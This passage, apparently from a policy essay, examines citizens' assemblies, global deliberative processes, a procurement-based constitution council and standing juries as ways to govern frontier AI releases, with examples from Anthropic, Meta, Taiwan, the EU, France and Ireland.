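| Meta, forum on bullying in virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Discussed in small groups online | Advice to Meta |
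| Meta, two forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each | Discussed chatbot transparency, culture and data retention | Advice on policies and products |

The Anthropic trial has the clearest record. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang et al., 2024) reports that 1,002 people contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. They used Polis, a website on which people agree or disagree with one another's statements but do not discuss them, so participants skipped the learning and discussion that distinguish an assembly from a survey. Anthropic's staff controlled the last step, in which researchers removed duplicates and reworded the popular statements as instructions for a model. Ovadya and colleagues note that the exercise would have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set its rules for accepting and rejecting statements in advance.

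Meta's forums came closer to an assembly, because participants talked to one another in moderated groups. According to Rose, who worked on them at Meta, the forums have since grown into a consortium of several companies. But the questions were about how a product should behave after release. A participant could say that a chatbot should remember less about its users, but not that Meta should keep a model's weights private.

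Landemore, who advised OpenAI's programme, says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. She also describes a 2025 project in which an Anthropic AI interviewed nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. The project was impressively fast, but it reached only people who already used Claude. A patient whose records a model might expose could not have taken part unless she also used Claude.

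### What governments have tried

Some public bodies have gone further because they can change the law. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers, asking for help with online scam advertisements that used faked images of celebrities. About 450 volunteers, chosen to resemble the population, discussed remedies in small online groups. In July parliament passed a law that made large platforms verify their advertisers. The government already wanted to act against fraud, so it is hard to say how much the volunteers influenced the law. Still, four months from discussion to law is fast, and software helped. The Loop's *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation* describes how an automated moderator balanced participation among hundreds of people at once, including in Taiwan's later forums on AI governance.

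Among US examples, Rose lists a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish County, panels in Utah, and a state programme called Engaged California. Such bodies can influence how local offices use AI, but a county has little power over when a company releases a model.

A European Union panel on democratic resilience advised an official who does have such power. About 150 people from all 27 member states took part in the three-month panel, which covered AI among many other subjects. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that they met three times and gave 23 recommendations to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act's powers over general-purpose models. The Commission said the proposals would "inform" its work, which is again level 1. The Commission could use the same method to ask citizens when Virkkunen should restrict a model, and promise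 them a written answer.

### Landemore and Tang's global assembly

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, want an assembly to address the speed of the whole industry. They describe a race between companies within a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home, because slowing down might let China win. If that race ended, companies would lose their best excuse for racing one another.

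Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma many people describe, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does. In Rousseau's story, hunters can share a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay.

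A country may slow down voluntarily if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Suppose, for illustration, that a joint slowdown is worth 10 to each country, racing is worth 6 whatever the other country does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country that sees a 50% chance that its rival will slow down expects 5 from slowing down and 6 from racing, so it races. If its confidence rises to 70%, it expects 7 from slowing down, so it slows down. Slowing down is the better choice whenever its confidence is above 60%.

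Landemore and Tang say that this assurance requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do part of the verification. But the companies engage the evaluators and set the thresholds they apply, so the evaluators' word would not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

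The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing against a rival that has slowed down were worth 12 instead of 6, a country would do better by racing whatever its rival did, and proof that the rival had slowed would only make cheating more attractive. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation needs enforcement. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. An official who thinks the lead would be safe and decisive will not accept this, and a citizens' assembly is unlikely to change his mind.

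The make-up of a global assembly might also deter governments. A random sample of 100 of the world's people would include about four Americans and 17 Chinese, and most of the rest would come from countries with no frontier company. This is a strong advantage for people who now have no say in releases, but it gives the US government little reason to obey the result. The Chinese government would also have to let its citizens speak freely, or other members might treat them as its delegates.

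Landemore's August essay describes how a worldwide process could begin before anyone had organised such an assembly. It has three stages:

- Chatbots ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and produce a draft within months.
- People from around the world discuss the draft with one another online, with AI moderators.
- Local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, send their results to a global assembly, which can ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

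The chatbots are the weakest part. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found that AI models' answers often reflect more extreme values than those of the average person in any of 88 countries, and that the models reduce the variety of people's moral views. A chatbot's summary could therefore distort what people said. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, judges that democratic institutions still lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation properly. Landemore accepts the risk for speed and relies on the later stages to correct the draft.

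No court could enforce the final text. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but find embarrassing to ignore. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on chips. The process would affect releases indirectly, by setting limits that governments could write into their own laws, such as a ban on publishing the weights of a model that can attack hospitals. It could not be used to decide whether a particular model should be released next month.

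Some of the groundwork for citizens' assemblies on AI exists. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a global assembly that was being set up with climate as its first subject. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to connect local assemblies with international negotiations, was still designing its model for community assemblies in September 2026.

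### Frazier's council for federal contracts

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a smaller plan that relies on the American government's buying power. A People's AI Constitution Council of 100 people, chosen at random to represent the country, would serve for two years. Its members would spend the first three months learning about AI and the constitutions that companies use to train their models.

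The council would then choose three constitutions from candidates submitted by companies, universities, nonprofit research groups and any member of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would check the candidates for gaps and report how models trained on each one behave. The chosen constitutions would last two years. If new capabilities made one of them inadequate, CAISI could recall the council and suggest amendments. The next council could keep, amend or replace the constitutions.

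The federal government would buy only models trained on one of the three. A company could ignore the council and give up those sales, but Frazier expects few to do so. He also expects businesses and other buyers to prefer models that meet the federal standard. The council would have more influence than a company forum because the government, with billions of dollars to spend, would insist on the result.

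Frazier's plan would also limit the government as a buyer. When the Defense Department demanded fewer restrictions on Claude in February 2026, the dispute was between officials and one company. Under a statute based on the plan, officials would have had to buy a model trained on a constitution that citizens had chosen. If the plan rested only on an executive order, a president could revoke the order during such a dispute.

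The council's power would cover how a model behaves, not whether or when a company releases it. A constitution could require a model to refuse to break into hospital systems. This would protect hospitals reasonably well while the model stayed on the developer's servers, but anyone with the weights could train the refusal away. The developer could also sell a differently trained version to everyone except the government, which Frazier expressly allows. To cover releases, the contract rule would need another condition, such as barring suppliers from publishing the weights of models above a certain level of cyber capability.

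### Who sets the question and picks the experts

Whoever organises an assembly can influence its answer. A company might ask members how polite a new model should be instead of whether to release it. It might also invite ten speakers to describe the benefits and only one to describe the dangers. Members have little time and no independent knowledge, so they may not notice what is missing.

Frazier's council has some of this weakness, since experts in government and industry would write its training material and CAISI would vet it. The 100,000-signature route helps, because it would let outsiders offer a constitution that no company would submit. A similar route could let them add to the training material.

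Other assemblies have found partial remedies. Since 2019 the German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent council of 24 citizens, chosen by lot, which picks the subjects for separate assemblies. The Cambridge board let opposing scientists question each other in front of it. An AI assembly could let the developer and a hospital association each call the same number of witnesses, and let members ask for others. Publishing the question and witness list early would let outsiders object before the hearings began.

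### When governments ignore the answer

France held a convention of 150 citizens on climate policy in 2019 and 2020. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but he rejected three of the 149 immediately, and the government weakened many others. In 2021 the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

Ireland had a better experience. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended replacing the constitutional ban on abortion. The recommendation was not binding, but it led to a review by a parliamentary committee and then a binding referendum in 2018, in which voters repealed the ban by 66% to 34%.

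Part of the difference is that Macron promised more than he delivered, while Ireland's parliament had committed itself only to considering the advice. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes a similar warning that online participation can attract many people without giving them influence unless institutions commit to using the results. For AI, a law could require the government or a review body to adopt each recommendation or explain its refusal within a fixed time. A hospital could then at least check whether the explanation dealt with its evidence.

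### Secret evidence

Jurors in American spying trials may have to see classified documents. The security rules for those trials do not require jurors to have a clearance, although the judge can tell them to keep what they learn secret. A developer might raise a similar secrecy concern about showing ordinary people test results that would help an attacker.

If each member had a 1% chance of revealing a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11% for a jury of 12 and 63% for an assembly of 100. But members seldom need the most dangerous details. To decide how long hospitals should have for repairs, they need to know that the model can exploit a flaw and how many weeks a repair takes, but not how the attack works. A few members, chosen by lot, could watch independent experts check the secret evidence and tell the others whether the summary they were given was fair.

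Rules made in advance avoid most of this problem. An assembly can decide what should happen when a model can break into hospital systems, even if its members have never seen such a model.

### Cost and time

France's climate convention cost more than €5 million and lasted about nine months. The cost is tiny compared with that of a frontier model, but two or three generations of models could come out in nine months. Ovadya and colleagues argue that democratic processes can be slow but don't have to be if someone invests in better methods. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests that discussion might slow things down just enough for decisions to be legitimate and safe. That delay is appealing when a model endangers hospitals, but not when it would help patients and adds no new risk.

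The cost depends heavily on whether members deliberate before or after a model is ready. Suppose an assembly costs $6 million and sets rules that apply to eight major releases over the next two years. That is $750,000 per release, and no finished model waits while members deliberate. If a jury instead spent ten days on each finished model, the delays would cost $80 million in total, at the $1 million a day assumed earlier. The assembly's rules might also delay some models, but only those that crossed a threshold.

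### Thresholds in advance or a jury for each release

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) recommends that assemblies set limits before an emergency, so that officials can act quickly within those limits. It also suggests asking assemblies afterwards whether an institution acted legitimately. Members have time to think about both tasks and don't have to judge a technical finding overnight.

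To protect hospitals, an assembly might decide that no developer may publish the weights of a model that can exploit an unrepaired flaw in widely used medical software. The ban would last until suppliers had had time to fix the flaw and hospitals had had time to install the fix. Experts would test each model and track the progress of repairs. Developers would know the rule before they spent money on training.

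Somebody still has to apply such a threshold. Austin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are creating a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate testing before release and the reporting of incidents. They modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Unlike that body, the new one has no federal agency supervising it. The companies could quickly adopt an assembly's thresholds through it, but they could also quickly abandon them.

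A standing jury would deal with the unexpected better than an assembly. If the assembly had considered only records, and a model then proved able to disable hospital ventilators, a jury could consider the new danger immediately. It could also hear why a particular release was urgent. Jurors who served for a year would become quicker with each case, but developers would also learn who they were and how to persuade them.

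Small juries are inconsistent, however. Suppose 60% of the public would allow a certain release, and two companies submit equally dangerous models to separate 12-person juries. If jurors vote as they would have before any discussion, the juries will reach opposite results about 45% of the time, and a developer that lost could fairly complain that a different jury might have approved its model. Two 100-person groups would disagree about 5% of the time. Discussion might bring jurors closer together. Requiring ten votes out of 12 would prevent narrow results but leave more cases undecided.

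An assembly should therefore set the ordinary rules, and a jury should hear only the cases those rules do not settle. The jury could have 50 or 100 members, chosen by lot from people who had served on recent assemblies, so that they would not need months of training. A statute would have to specify who can call a jury, because a developer with the sole power to call one would never do so over a release it wanted. If the hospital's association could request a jury by producing evidence of a danger the assembly had not considered, the hospital could be heard by people independent of the company. While the jury deliberated, the default could be the same as in the 60-day review, with hosting allowed and publication on hold.
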